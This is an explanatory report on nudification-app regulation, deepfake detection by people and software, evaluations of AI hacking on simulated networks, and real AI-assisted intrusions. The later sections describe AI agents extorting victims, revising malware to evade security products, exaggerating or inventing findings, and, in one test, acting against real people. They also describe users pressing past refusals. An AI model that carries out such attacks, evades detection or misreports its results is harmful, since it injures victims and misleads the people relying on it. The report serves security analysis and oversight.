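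If a child uses Report Remove to report an illegal image before anyone has posted it, the Internet Watch Foundation can work to block it from being shared. This spares the child from chasing copies, but only if the child knows about the image in time.

### Banning the tools

Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned selling, supplying or using an AI system in the EU to make sexual images of real people without their consent, or to make child sexual abuse material. According to *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Stanciuc, 2026), providers of general image tools must also build in safeguards against such use, so the law covers products like Grok as well as dedicated nudify sites. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In Britain, anyone who develops an AI model designed to produce realistic child abuse material faces up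 to five years in prison.

On the day the EU ban took effect, nine of the ten biggest nudify sites were still online. Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, found that most of the biggest sites remained accessible in at least two EU countries and that outsiders couldn't verify their safeguards. The Austrian Green party went further, saying in a press release that none of the tested sites had effective protection (Grüne, 2026). Most operators did not withdraw before the ban began, although EU lawmakers had agreed on it in May, but a first-day check can't show what the ban will eventually achieve.

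Enforcement had barely started. National authorities share the job with the European Commission's AI Office, but Austria had not yet named an authority. Ireland, where Google and Meta have their European headquarters, had set up an office only five months earlier. The Commission's guidelines on how the ban applies are still a draft, open for comment until 8 January 2027. The one leading site that appeared to have gone offline came under Estonian law, which fits the idea that the ban will work best on operators within reach of an EU government, since a large fine does little to deter an anonymous operator abroad.

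Regulators can instead pressure the companies that bring such operators their customers. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply* describes app stores as often the main route to these apps and search engines as another. The Commission has asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they are doing to stop the spread. Removing an app would probably deter some casual users, including children, but it does nothing about websites, which received the 38 million visits in October. Shultz and colleagues therefore want similar duties for payment companies, web hosts and the firms that register domain names, since a paid service struggles to operate without them. None of these measures would stop someone who runs an open-weight model at home, because no app store, host or payment company is involved.

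## Can people or software recognise a deepfake?

People recognise most kinds of deepfake more often than they would by guessing, but they make too many mistakes to rely on their eyes and ears for an important decision. Detection software can be very accurate on fakes that resemble its training data, but it may do no better than guessing on fakes from a newer generator.

### How well do people do?

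In a typical experiment, participants label clips as real or fake. If half the clips are fake, someone who guesses gets 50% right on average. The score for fakes means little without the score for real clips, because someone who labels every clip fake scores 100% on the fakes and 0% on the real clips.

Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, tested 524 people on pictures of faces from five generators. Before training, people who saw one picture at a time got about 57% right with the oldest generator, from 2020, about 78% with GPT-5 and about 89% with Stable Diffusion 3.5. The newer fakes were easier to spot, probably because they looked too polished. The researchers used pictures as the generators produced them, whereas a fraudster can choose the most convincing one.

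Recent deepfake videos are harder to recognise. Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026), in *DF26*, showed about 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, silent five-second clips of people speaking. The volunteers caught 52.6% of the fakes, which came from seven recent generators, and called only 24% of the real videos fake. If the fakes had looked just like real videos, the volunteers would have caught only about 24% of them, so they could often see a difference. The paper therefore overstates the result when it calls 52.6% barely above chance and uses the subtitle "We Cannot Tell Fake From Real Anymore". However, the volunteers caught only 25% of the clips that one open-weight generator made from a real opening frame, which suggests that they couldn't tell those clips from real footage at all.

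People did somewhat better in two other experiments. In *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos* (Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian, 2026), people correctly judged 74% of videos from a standard collection and 78% of phone videos shot at home. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), 195 people judged two real and two fake videos each. They were less accurate on the fakes but just as confident, so confidence is a poor guide to accuracy.

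Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Is this real?*, tested two large groups of students, one on faces and one on videos. The group shown faces did no better than guessing. Those faces came from the same 2020 generator that people found hardest in Guo and colleagues' experiment. The group shown videos did better, but the videos came from an old collection.

The largest experiment on voices is an online game in which 1,768 people judged speech from 138 systems. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) compared the results with a similar game from 2021. Accuracy on fake voices had barely changed, but accuracy on real voices had fallen from 72.7% to 64.1%. They conclude that people increasingly distrust genuine recordings. They may be right, but at least two of the three collections of real speech were newer than the 2021 game, so some of the fall may be because the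 recordings were harder to judge.

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, ran an experiment that is closer to what happens in fraud, where a grandmother on the phone, for example, wonders whether the caller is her grandson and probably isn't thinking about AI. They played pairs of clips to 304 people and asked whether the speaker was the same, without mentioning AI. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, listeners said "same" about 80% of the time. When the clips came from two real people with similar voices, the median listener said "same" 11% of the time. A separate group of 300 listeners judged whether each voice was real or AI-generated, and found that harder.

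The table lists six of these results, newest first. Guessing would give an average of 50%.

| Experiment | People | Material | Fakes judged correctly | Real items judged correctly | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shykula and colleagues | about 118 | Silent videos | 53% | 76% | 64% |
| Müller and Choong | 1,768 | Voices | 71% | 64% | 68% |
| *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* | 195 | Videos | 72% | 79% | 76% |
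| Pehlivanoglu and colleagues | 1,901 | Videos | 50% | 75% | 63% |
| Pehlivanoglu and colleagues | 2,203 | Faces | 31% | 67% | 49% |
| Barrington and colleagues | 300 | Voices | 61% | 67% | 64% |

None of these experiments put people on a live call. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) came closer by playing the first 10 to 15 seconds of scam calls to 22 people, who scored below chance. The sample was small, and the listeners couldn't question the caller. A real conversation gives the victim more chances to notice something odd but also lets the criminal apply pressure. Better evidence is needed soon, because a researcher writing in Fortune (2025) expected deepfakes to move from prepared clips to live video calls during 2026.

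### Does training or a warning help?

Training helps somewhat, especially with pictures. Guo and colleagues gave people a short video lesson and practice questions, and accuracy rose significantly in 13 of 20 test conditions. The largest gain, 23 percentage points, was among people who had learned the typical flaws of the generator they were then tested on. General training lowered accuracy on single pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5 by about 7 points. This is a problem in practice because a victim rarely knows which generator a criminal has used. The benefits seemed to last, as 342 participants who took another test five months later had not become significantly less accurate.

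Training can also make people too suspicious. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier lessons on fake faces raised accuracy on fakes by nearly 20 points but lowered it on real faces by 5. The paper's own 30-minute session for 32 US intelligence analysts avoided this problem. Overall accuracy rose 9 points from 72%, mainly because the analysts got better at recognising real pictures. With so few analysts, the true gain could be between about 3 and 15 points.

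The evidence that training helps people recognise fake voices is weaker. Players of Müller and Choong's game, who learned the right answer after each clip, scored 67% in their first five rounds and 71% after more than 15. Some of that difference may be because better players kept playing. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed listeners' brain responses to fake speech but did not improve their ability to recognise it.

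A general warning about deepfakes doesn't tell people what to look for. In an older experiment, researchers told participants that at least one of five Tom Cruise videos was fake. Only 21.6% picked the right one, according to PsyPost's *experiment reveals limited ability to spot deepfakes even with prior warnings*. Random guessing would succeed 20% of the time. Even a warning about a specific video doesn't fully protect people. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) showed people a fake confession to a crime or moral transgression, and it still influenced viewers who knew from a warning that it was fake.

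### How detection software works

Most detectors are neural networks that developers train on files labelled real or fake. The network learns to use traces that generators leave behind, such as odd blurring around a face or faint patterns that people can't see. It then gives each new file a score, and the user decides how high the score must be for the file to be flagged.

This method can fail because different generators leave different traces. A detector that has learned the flaws of older face-swapping tools may miss a fake made by a newer model. Social media sites also compress and resize uploads, which can blur the traces. The network may also have learned a pattern in its training data that has nothing to do with fakery. If all the real videos came from one website, for example, it might only have learned to recognise that website's videos.

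*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) tested detectors on deepfakes that had circulated on social media in 2024. It scored each detector by AUC, the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher "fake" score than a randomly chosen real file. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Compared with their results on academic collections, the AUC of freely available detectors fell by an average of 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images. A detector that loses half of a near-perfect AUC is no better than guessing.

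Newer tests have found the same weakness. Shykula and colleagues tested nine detectors, all trained on a 2019 collection of altered faces. On the new videos, none exceeded an AUC of 0.70, and the detector that had scored best on another face collection fell from 0.94 to 0.50. The 95 detectors that Postiglione and colleagues tested were right 61% of the time on the standard collection and 54% on the home videos, well below people's scores. *VendorBench-100* (2026), which reviews earlier evaluations, notes that commercial detectors have scored markedly lower on real-world material than their marketing claims.

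Software can still beat people when its training data are suitable. A voice detector that ran alongside Müller and Choong's game was right 94.5% of the time, compared with 69% for the players. Even on the type of synthetic speech where it did worst, it was right 84% of the time.

People and software also tend to make different mistakes. Postiglione and colleagues found that people mostly missed fakes, while software mostly flagged real videos as fake. Pooling many people's judgements raised accuracy to 89% on the standard collection and 93% on the home videos. Adding the software's judgements raised accuracy on the standard collection to 94% but left it about the same on the home videos. It also eliminated the remaining cases where the group was confidently wrong.

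### Why most alarms can be false

When fakes are rare, even an accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a bank receives 100,000 calls, of which 100 are fake, and its detector is right 95% of the time on both real and fake calls. It catches 95 of the fakes, but it also flags 5% of the 99,900 real calls, or 4,995. Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms are correct, about 2%, and staff who keep finding false alarms will probably start to ignore the alarms. At the accuracy Barrington and colleagues measured, people without software would do worse, catching about 61 of the fakes and wrongly suspecting more than 32,000 real callers.

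The bank would need to cut the false alarm rate from 5% to about 0.1% for half the alarms to be real. Alternatively, it could run the detector only on the riskiest calls. If one in 20 callers who ask to send a large sum to a new account is fake, half the alarms will be real even with a 5% false alarm rate.

False alarms matter much less where fakes are common. Hany Farid, one of the researchers behind the voice-clone experiments, estimates that half of the content widely viewed online is fake, according to CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect* (2026). If so, 95% of the same detector's alarms on that content would be correct. A detector can therefore be useful to a social media site even if it is nearly useless to a bank that checks every call.

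### Watermarks and signed records of origin

Another approach is to mark files when they are created. A watermark is a pattern, usually too faint for people to notice, that an AI generator builds into a picture, video or recording. If software finds the pattern, the file very probably came from that generator, at least in part. The watermark doesn't prove that anyone meant to deceive, since people use the same generators to make adverts and birthday cards.

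A signed record of origin is better suited to showing that a file is genuine. A camera or editing program attaches a statement of how it made or changed the file and signs it with a secret cryptographic key. A valid signature proves that the holder of the key issued the record and that nobody has altered the file since. It does not prove that the scene was real, because a camera would also sign a photo of a staged car crash.

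A missing watermark or signed record doesn't show whether something is a deepfake. Most genuine photos have no signed record because most cameras don't produce one, and a deepfake from an open-weight model may never have had a watermark. People can also remove either one.

Use of these marks is growing but patchy. Google adds a watermark called SynthID to the output of its own generators. An industry group called C2PA, whose members include Adobe and Microsoft, publishes the main standard for signed records, and some newer cameras and phones support it. The EU's labelling rules should lead more companies to mark AI-generated content, but a criminal can choose a model that leaves no mark. Signed records also don't help on an ordinary phone call, because there is no file to attach them to.

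It is also unclear how much people use this information when they have it. Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026) found in *I Hear, Therefore I Trust* that labels describing a recording's origin had no significant overall effect on whether listeners recognised synthetic speech, although the study tested only 47 people.

### Can detection keep pace?

There is some evidence that tuning or retraining can improve detection software. In *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025) better tuned a simple, freely available method that had done poorly on Deepfake-Eval-2024. It reached 81% accuracy, compared with 82% for the best commercial detector. Shykula and colleagues retrained a detector on videos from one new generator, and its average AUC across all the generators rose from 0.76 to 0.82. But when they retrained it on videos from a different generator,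 the average fell to 0.72. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) describes a system whose developers keep updating it as new fakes appear.

Detector updates usually come after a new generator is already in use. A social media site can rescan old posts with an updated detector, but a company that has sent $5 million to a criminal can't count on getting it back.

*The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) argues that organisations can no longer accept a familiar voice or face without verification. This is the stronger position for payments and account access. Checks such as calling back on a known number work regardless of how good deepfake detectors are, and they also stop human impersonators who use no AI. These checks have to be routine because people don't reliably check when it matters. *Experiencing Deceptive AI*, a study of deepfake fraud victims, found that they were more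 likely to believe impersonations of people they knew moderately well, and less likely to check them.

These checks slow down honest customers and can lock out someone who has lost their phone. They also don't help a newspaper that receives an anonymous video or a site that has to find sexual deepfakes among millions of uploads. Detectors are still useful in those cases, provided a person reviews the result before anything serious depends on it. Banks and employers have less reason to wait for better detectors, since they can usually confirm who is calling in some other way.

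## How well do AI models hack when tested?

The best AI models can now break into a well-protected simulated company network without human help. Researchers test hacking ability mainly in three ways. In puzzles, a model tries to get past a single security measure in isolation. In searches for flaws, it examines real, widely used software for weaknesses the developers missed. In cyber ranges, it tries to break into a simulated network built for the test, usually with no one actively defending it.

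### Puzzle competitions

In a "capture the flag" competition, players break into small, deliberately vulnerable systems to find a hidden piece of text called the flag. Scoring is easy, because a player either has the flag or doesn't. But each puzzle tests only a few skills, and players know that a solution exists, whereas a real target may have no weakness an attacker can use.

In 2025, an AI agent made news by placing in the top 5% of a major competition. Models have since improved so much that many puzzles no longer challenge them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, uses a set of expert-level tasks that no model could complete before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

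AISI also tracks progress by how long a human expert would need for the tasks a model can do. It estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the length of tasks the best models could complete doubled about every 4.7 months between late 2024 and February 2026. Mythos Preview then solved all six of the longest tasks, which take experts 8 to 12 hours, on every attempt. AISI had timed people on only a few of these tasks, so the hours are rough estimates. A bigger problem is that once a model solves every task, the test can't measure how much better the next model is.

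AI has probably changed human hacking competitions too. The company Hack The Box found that two teams solved every puzzle in its annual business competition in 2024, three in 2025 and 15 in 2026. AI may explain much of that rise, but Hack The Box's *The AI Accelerated Cyber Team* notes that the number and mix of puzzles also changed.

### Searches for flaws in real software

A search for flaws is closer to real life, because nobody knows in advance whether there is anything to find. The model searches a real program, such as a web browser, for zero-days. Testers may also ask it to write an exploit, a working attack that uses the flaw. This kind of test leaves out the rest of the attack, such as finding a target that runs the program, locating valuable data and avoiding detection.

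In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it had used Mythos Preview to find thousands of zero-days in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system. Many were critical. The company withheld the model from the public and gave access only to a consortium of technology companies, under a programme called Project Glasswing, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026). Anthropic hoped this would help give defenders a lasting advantage.

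Outsiders could not check the full count at the time, because publishing the details of an unfixed flaw would help attackers. Later events make the count more believable. In November, Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said that major technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. The project that maintains Linux, a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand in its core in one month. Horne said that AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever, as Martin reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026). Those fixes don't confirm Anthropic's number, since many companies and models contributed to them.

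Tests that use publicly known flaws are easier to score but can overstate a model's ability. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of whether a model can exploit such flaws. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that it also found new zero-days in browsers and operating systems. But noze's *GPT-6 Astra* notes that the model scored 39% on a version of ExploitBench rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The older flaws may have been in its training data, or the newer ones may be harder. Either way, the 39% score better indicates how the model would do on a flaw that has just become public, and it is still high enough to worry anyone who is slow to install updates.

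### Whole attacks on simulated networks

A cyber range tests whether a model can complete an entire attack chain. One of AISI's first ranges, The Last Ones, simulates a small, weakly defended company network. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The models started with access to the network, and nobody was defending it.

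| Results published | Model | Range | Complete attacks | Defence during the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | 0 of 10 | None |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | None |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | None |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | None |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | None |
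| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None | Automatic only |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 finished runs | Automatic only |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | Automatic only |

With only ten attempts, the improvement from three successes to six on The Last Ones could be luck. The newer version of Mythos Preview also solved Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial equipment, which no model had done before. That makes a real improvement more likely.

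Even a 30% success rate could be enough for a patient attacker. Someone who tries five times has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts are independent. On a real network, though, each failure might alert the victim.

Zero Energy is much harder than either of those ranges. AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed its design. It follows many good security practices, and AISI did not plant a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models solved it anyway. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) quotes Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive: "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

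*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI gave the models only a goal. The models ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do on its earlier ranges.

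The result is somewhat weaker than it sounds, because a mistake in the network's set-up let the models bypass its outer layer of defence. AISI had also turned off some Windows protections that didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest updates. These problems can't fully explain the result, since GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantages and failed every time.

OpenAI rates both Astra models as "Critical" for hacking. It gives this rating to models that can either find and exploit flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. AISI said that its results support the rating.

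The security firm Irregular was more cautious than AISI. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concluded that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but found no successful attacks on "fully hardened" targets. Both could be right, because they tested the model on different targets and no standard defines how much protection makes a target hardened.

### Do people hack better with AI?

Tests of models working alone don't measure uplift, which is how much AI helps people hack. The best controlled study of hacking uplift is a randomised trial that RAND ran for AISI, reported in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). Between September 2025 and January 2026, the researchers asked 157 participants to attempt hacking challenges and gave half of them access to leading AI models of 2025, including GPT-5 and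 Claude Opus 4.1.

The trial found little clear uplift from AI. On the easiest of three attack chains, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for participants with technical backgrounds. Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast. Most of these differences were not statistically significant. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI.

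This is weak evidence that AI didn't help. If half the participants were novices, only about 40 novices had AI and about 40 didn't, so the margin of error on the difference could be as large as 22 points. A true gain of 18 points would matter a lot, but a trial this small could easily fail to confirm it.

Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain, perhaps because AI taught them the basics or motivated them to keep going. Safeguards slowed people down. Half of the participants with AI had at least one request refused, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups.

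The trial's chatbots were soon out of date. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, using models available to the public in April 2026. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers gave it simple instructions that contained no real hacking knowledge and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

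The researchers conclude that anyone who can install the agent could now solve challenges that defeated nearly everyone in the trial. That is plausible, but no novices took part, and a beginner might give up or misread an error. In at least one case, a model also built on progress left by a different model, which made its task easier. A new randomised trial with agents instead of chatbots would give a much better answer.

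Two other comparisons are less informative. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports that in a three-day competition, experienced teams did better with AI agents and less skilled teams did worse. This conflicts with the hint in RAND's trial that novices gain more. The competition was larger, with 120 AI-assisted teams and 958 human-only ones, but if teams chose whether to use AI, the groups may have differed in other ways. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) describes a systems engineer with no hacking experience who solved four of five puzzles with AI, but one person's score isn't enough to measure uplift.

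### What if someone were defending the network?

The most serious objection to the range results is that nobody was watching for intruders. Zero Energy had software that automatically protects individual computers, but no security team or AI system to respond to a break-in. On The Last Ones, the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. In a real company, staff who notice an intruder in the third hour may be able to stop an attack that takes 15 hours.

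Some evidence suggests that models are worse at hiding than at breaking in. In Irregular's tests, the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51% on evasion and GPT-6 Astra scored 52%. Scores rose more on network attacks, from 94% to 100%, and on finding and exploiting flaws, from 85% to 100%. If evasion has stalled, results on the ranges probably overstate the danger to companies with good security teams, but not to the many companies that have none.

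Test networks are also tidier than real ones. Zero Energy had no real users, no cloud services and none of the old systems that most organisations have. This could make it either harder or easier to attack than a real target. A forgotten server with an old password is easy to break into, but a large, messy network takes longer to explore.

Other limits of the tests make the models look less capable than they are. AISI thinks that a bigger budget, better software around the model or a person steering it could all improve the results. AISI also paused its highest-risk cyber tests after agents in one of them acted against real people, and resumed most of its testing around the start of October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

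AISI tested the OpenAI models on Zero Energy with their cyber safeguards switched off, so an ordinary customer should find them less helpful. OpenAI reports that, in testing, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to get round its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also monitors accounts and applies stricter rules to users it considers risky.

Open-weight models weaken this protection, because anyone can remove their safeguards and the developer can't recall them. Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in November 2026, performed about as well as Anthropic's June model Claude Mythos 5 on three of AISI's newer, better-protected ranges. Neither completed the hardest range, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). In July, AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven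 months behind the best closed ones at hacking. If that gap holds, an open-weight model will match GPT-6.2 Astra between about March and June 2027.

### Do defenders gain as much?

Defenders can use the same skills. A software company can have a model search its own product for flaws and fix them before anyone attacks. Anthropic argues that AI will also produce new software with far fewer security bugs. If so, tests that measure only attack give a one-sided picture, a criticism Sperisen and colleagues make of their own challenges.

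Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders. He argued in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, 2026). A hospital, for example, must make sure that an AI agent's changes to its systems don't block access to patient records, while a criminal doesn't have to keep those systems working. Finding a flaw also protects customers only after the software's maker has written an update and they have installed it, and attackers can still exploit the flaw against any customer who hasn't.

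Events so far fit both arguments. In the months before September 2026, software makers issued fixes at record rates, and officials had seen no comparable rise in attacks. By late November, the NCSC was reporting "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The agency said attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and AI was reducing the margin for error for organisations that neglect basic security. Large companies that can fix flaws within days may therefore benefit overall, while a small firm that rarely updates its software faces faster and cheaper attacks and gets little of the benefit.

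## How has AI changed attacks that people still direct?

Hackers first used AI mainly for advice and code. In some attacks, AI now carries out most of the steps, while people choose the targets, approve the important steps and decide what to do with the stolen data. This lets one person attack many organisations at once and finish some thefts within hours. It is far less clear how much AI has increased the total harm from hacking.

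### From assisted to supervised attacks

In the summer of 2025, a criminal used Claude Code to extort money from organisations in several countries. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025), the attacks affected at least 17 organisations in a single month, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions.

Claude looked for organisations with weak defences, helped the criminal break in and sorted the stolen data. It then went through the victims' finances to work out how much each might pay, and wrote the ransom notes. Most demands were between $75,000 and $500,000, in Bitcoin. The criminal threatened to publish the victims' files instead of locking them as many extortionists do.

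The criminal gave Claude written instructions on how to work and stayed closely involved during the break-ins, so the case falls between an assisted and a supervised attack. Anthropic did not say whether anyone paid, so the demands are a poor guide to the money lost. The people whose medical and financial records the criminal took were harmed whether or not anyone paid.

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a clearer example of a supervised attack. It attributed the operation to the Chinese state and named the attackers GTG-1002, after "generative threat group", its label for groups that misuse AI. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published in November, reports that the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed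 that the attackers got into "a handful" of them.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work. People picked the targets and had to approve when to start breaking in, when to use stolen passwords to go deeper into a network, and which data to take. In one example, Claude worked for 1 to 4 hours, and a person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing its findings and approving the next stage. In another, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours extracting and sorting a database, and a person spent 5 to 20 minutes deciding what to keep.

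Claude also made the attackers' work harder. It often exaggerated what it had found and sometimes made things up. It reported passwords that did not work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The attackers had to check everything it claimed, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

### How good is the evidence on GTG-1002?

Several security experts doubted Anthropic's account. According to heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, the researcher Daniel Card called it "a marketing stunt", and Kevin Beaumont objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the digital traces that other organisations can use to check whether the same attackers have been in their systems. The Stack reported similar complaints. It also reported that Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, told a US senator worried about the attack that he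 was being "played by people who want regulatory capture".

Beaumont's objection is the most serious of these. Without the traces or the victims' names, outsiders can't confirm that the attackers worked for China or that Claude did most of the work. But Anthropic could read what the attackers asked Claude to do, which is good evidence of how they used it.

TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reports that Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, doubted that attackers could get models to do things that nobody else could. He asked why models would give attackers what they want 90% of the time. However, Anthropic's figure measures Claude's share of the work, and Claude could have failed at much of that work. Tentler's doubt about what models can do is also less convincing since a newer Claude model completed a whole simulated attack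 in April 2026. That result makes an operation like GTG-1002 more believable, but it can't confirm what an older model did in September 2025.

The 80% to 90% figure also depends heavily on what Anthropic counts as work. In the first example above, Claude did about 96% of the work measured by time. Its share was probably even higher measured by the number of actions, but zero measured by the number of decisions to go ahead with a break-in. Anthropic based its estimate on the volume and pattern of activity, which reached several operations per second, too many for a person to direct individually. Ordinary hacking software is also faster than people, though, so speed alone doesn't show how much judgement Claude exercised.

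The group relied overwhelmingly on publicly available hacking tools. Critics took this as a sign that little had changed, but Anthropic concluded that other groups could soon copy the approach because it needed so little special software. Later cases support Anthropic on this point.

### A new flaw and a six-hour theft

In May 2026, Google reported the first zero-day attack code that it believed criminals had developed with AI. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), the criminals planned to use it against many targets at once. The code exploited a flaw in a popular program for managing computer systems, letting someone with a valid password get past the second login check. Google told the program's maker about the flaw and thinks this may have stopped the attack before it began.

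Google had "high confidence" that AI had helped find the flaw and write the code that exploited it. The code was as neat as a textbook example, with far more explanatory notes than a criminal would need, and it included an invented severity score. These features are fairly strong evidence that a model wrote the code, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, because a person could have found it and then asked a model for the code. Google argues that the flaw was a mistake in the program's logic, which AI models are good at spotting and older automated tools tend to miss, but human experts find such mistakes too.

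According to The Next Web, Google said the criminals already had "a strong record of high-profile incidents and mass exploitation". AI may have helped them find a flaw that they would otherwise have had to buy or spend longer looking for.

The second case shows how much time AI can save. Investigators at Mandiant, Google's incident-response unit, traced a mass theft of passwords and other credentials to an attacker who was probably after money. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports that the attacker first broke into one organisation's cloud systems, then used AI agents to steal thousands of credentials in under six hours. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* adds that this time included planning the campaign and building the software for it. The attacker gave the agents a simple request and a set of prepared instructions,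 and they did the searching and fixed problems as they came up.

Google described the theft, which took place between April and June, in its third-quarter report in September. According to CyberInsider, Google considered the case important for its speed and for how little help the agents needed, and saw no new hacking technique in it. The agents did not need continuous human input, but the attacker may have stepped in occasionally. If the attacker never did, the theft itself was close to an unattended attack.

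Some of the "thousands of credentials" stolen may have been out of date, and the thief may never have used others, so the count may overstate the harm. The speed is more worrying. John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, expects criminals to favour attacks that are "faster than we can respond to". A company whose staff review security alerts each morning might not learn of a six-hour attack until it was over.

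### Spies and data thieves

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes operations it stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. The company chose them because they were notable, so they are not typical of misuse. In the hacking cases, it found no malicious use of its strongest models, Fable and Mythos.

One group, GTG-20006, appears to be Russian, and Anthropic links it to Midnight Blizzard, a well-known group of state hackers. Anthropic found that GTG-20006 had targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The targets included ministries, embassies, think tanks and makers of military drones.

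The group used AI at every stage, from researching targets to organising hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. When security products began to recognise its malicious software, AI agents revised the software until the products no longer recognised it. In the past, defenders could slow a group down by learning to recognise its tools, because its programmers then had to spend time replacing them. Anthropic argues that AI saves attackers much of that time. People in the group still chose each target, and they stepped in mainly to improve the agents' instructions.

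The group copied whole mailboxes from at least two makers of drone parts and stole all the development software for a drone's vision system. It took more than 300,000 national identity records and registry data on over half a million companies from a government technology authority in North Africa. It also took email from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office.

The second operation, GTG-50014, was criminal. Anthropic suspects that the people behind it were affiliates of ShinyHunters, a loose collective known for stealing data and demanding money not to publish it. One affiliate broke into an online software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The affiliate then stole more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, which keep users signed in, from over 40 corporate tenants (separate customer areas within a shared online service). The theft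 took about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all the work.

Other affiliates took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and broke into airline systems that held tens of millions of passenger records. In one attack, they went from a single stolen token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Anthropic notes that these operators often did not understand the systems they were stealing from. They gave the AI a general goal and left it to work out the details.

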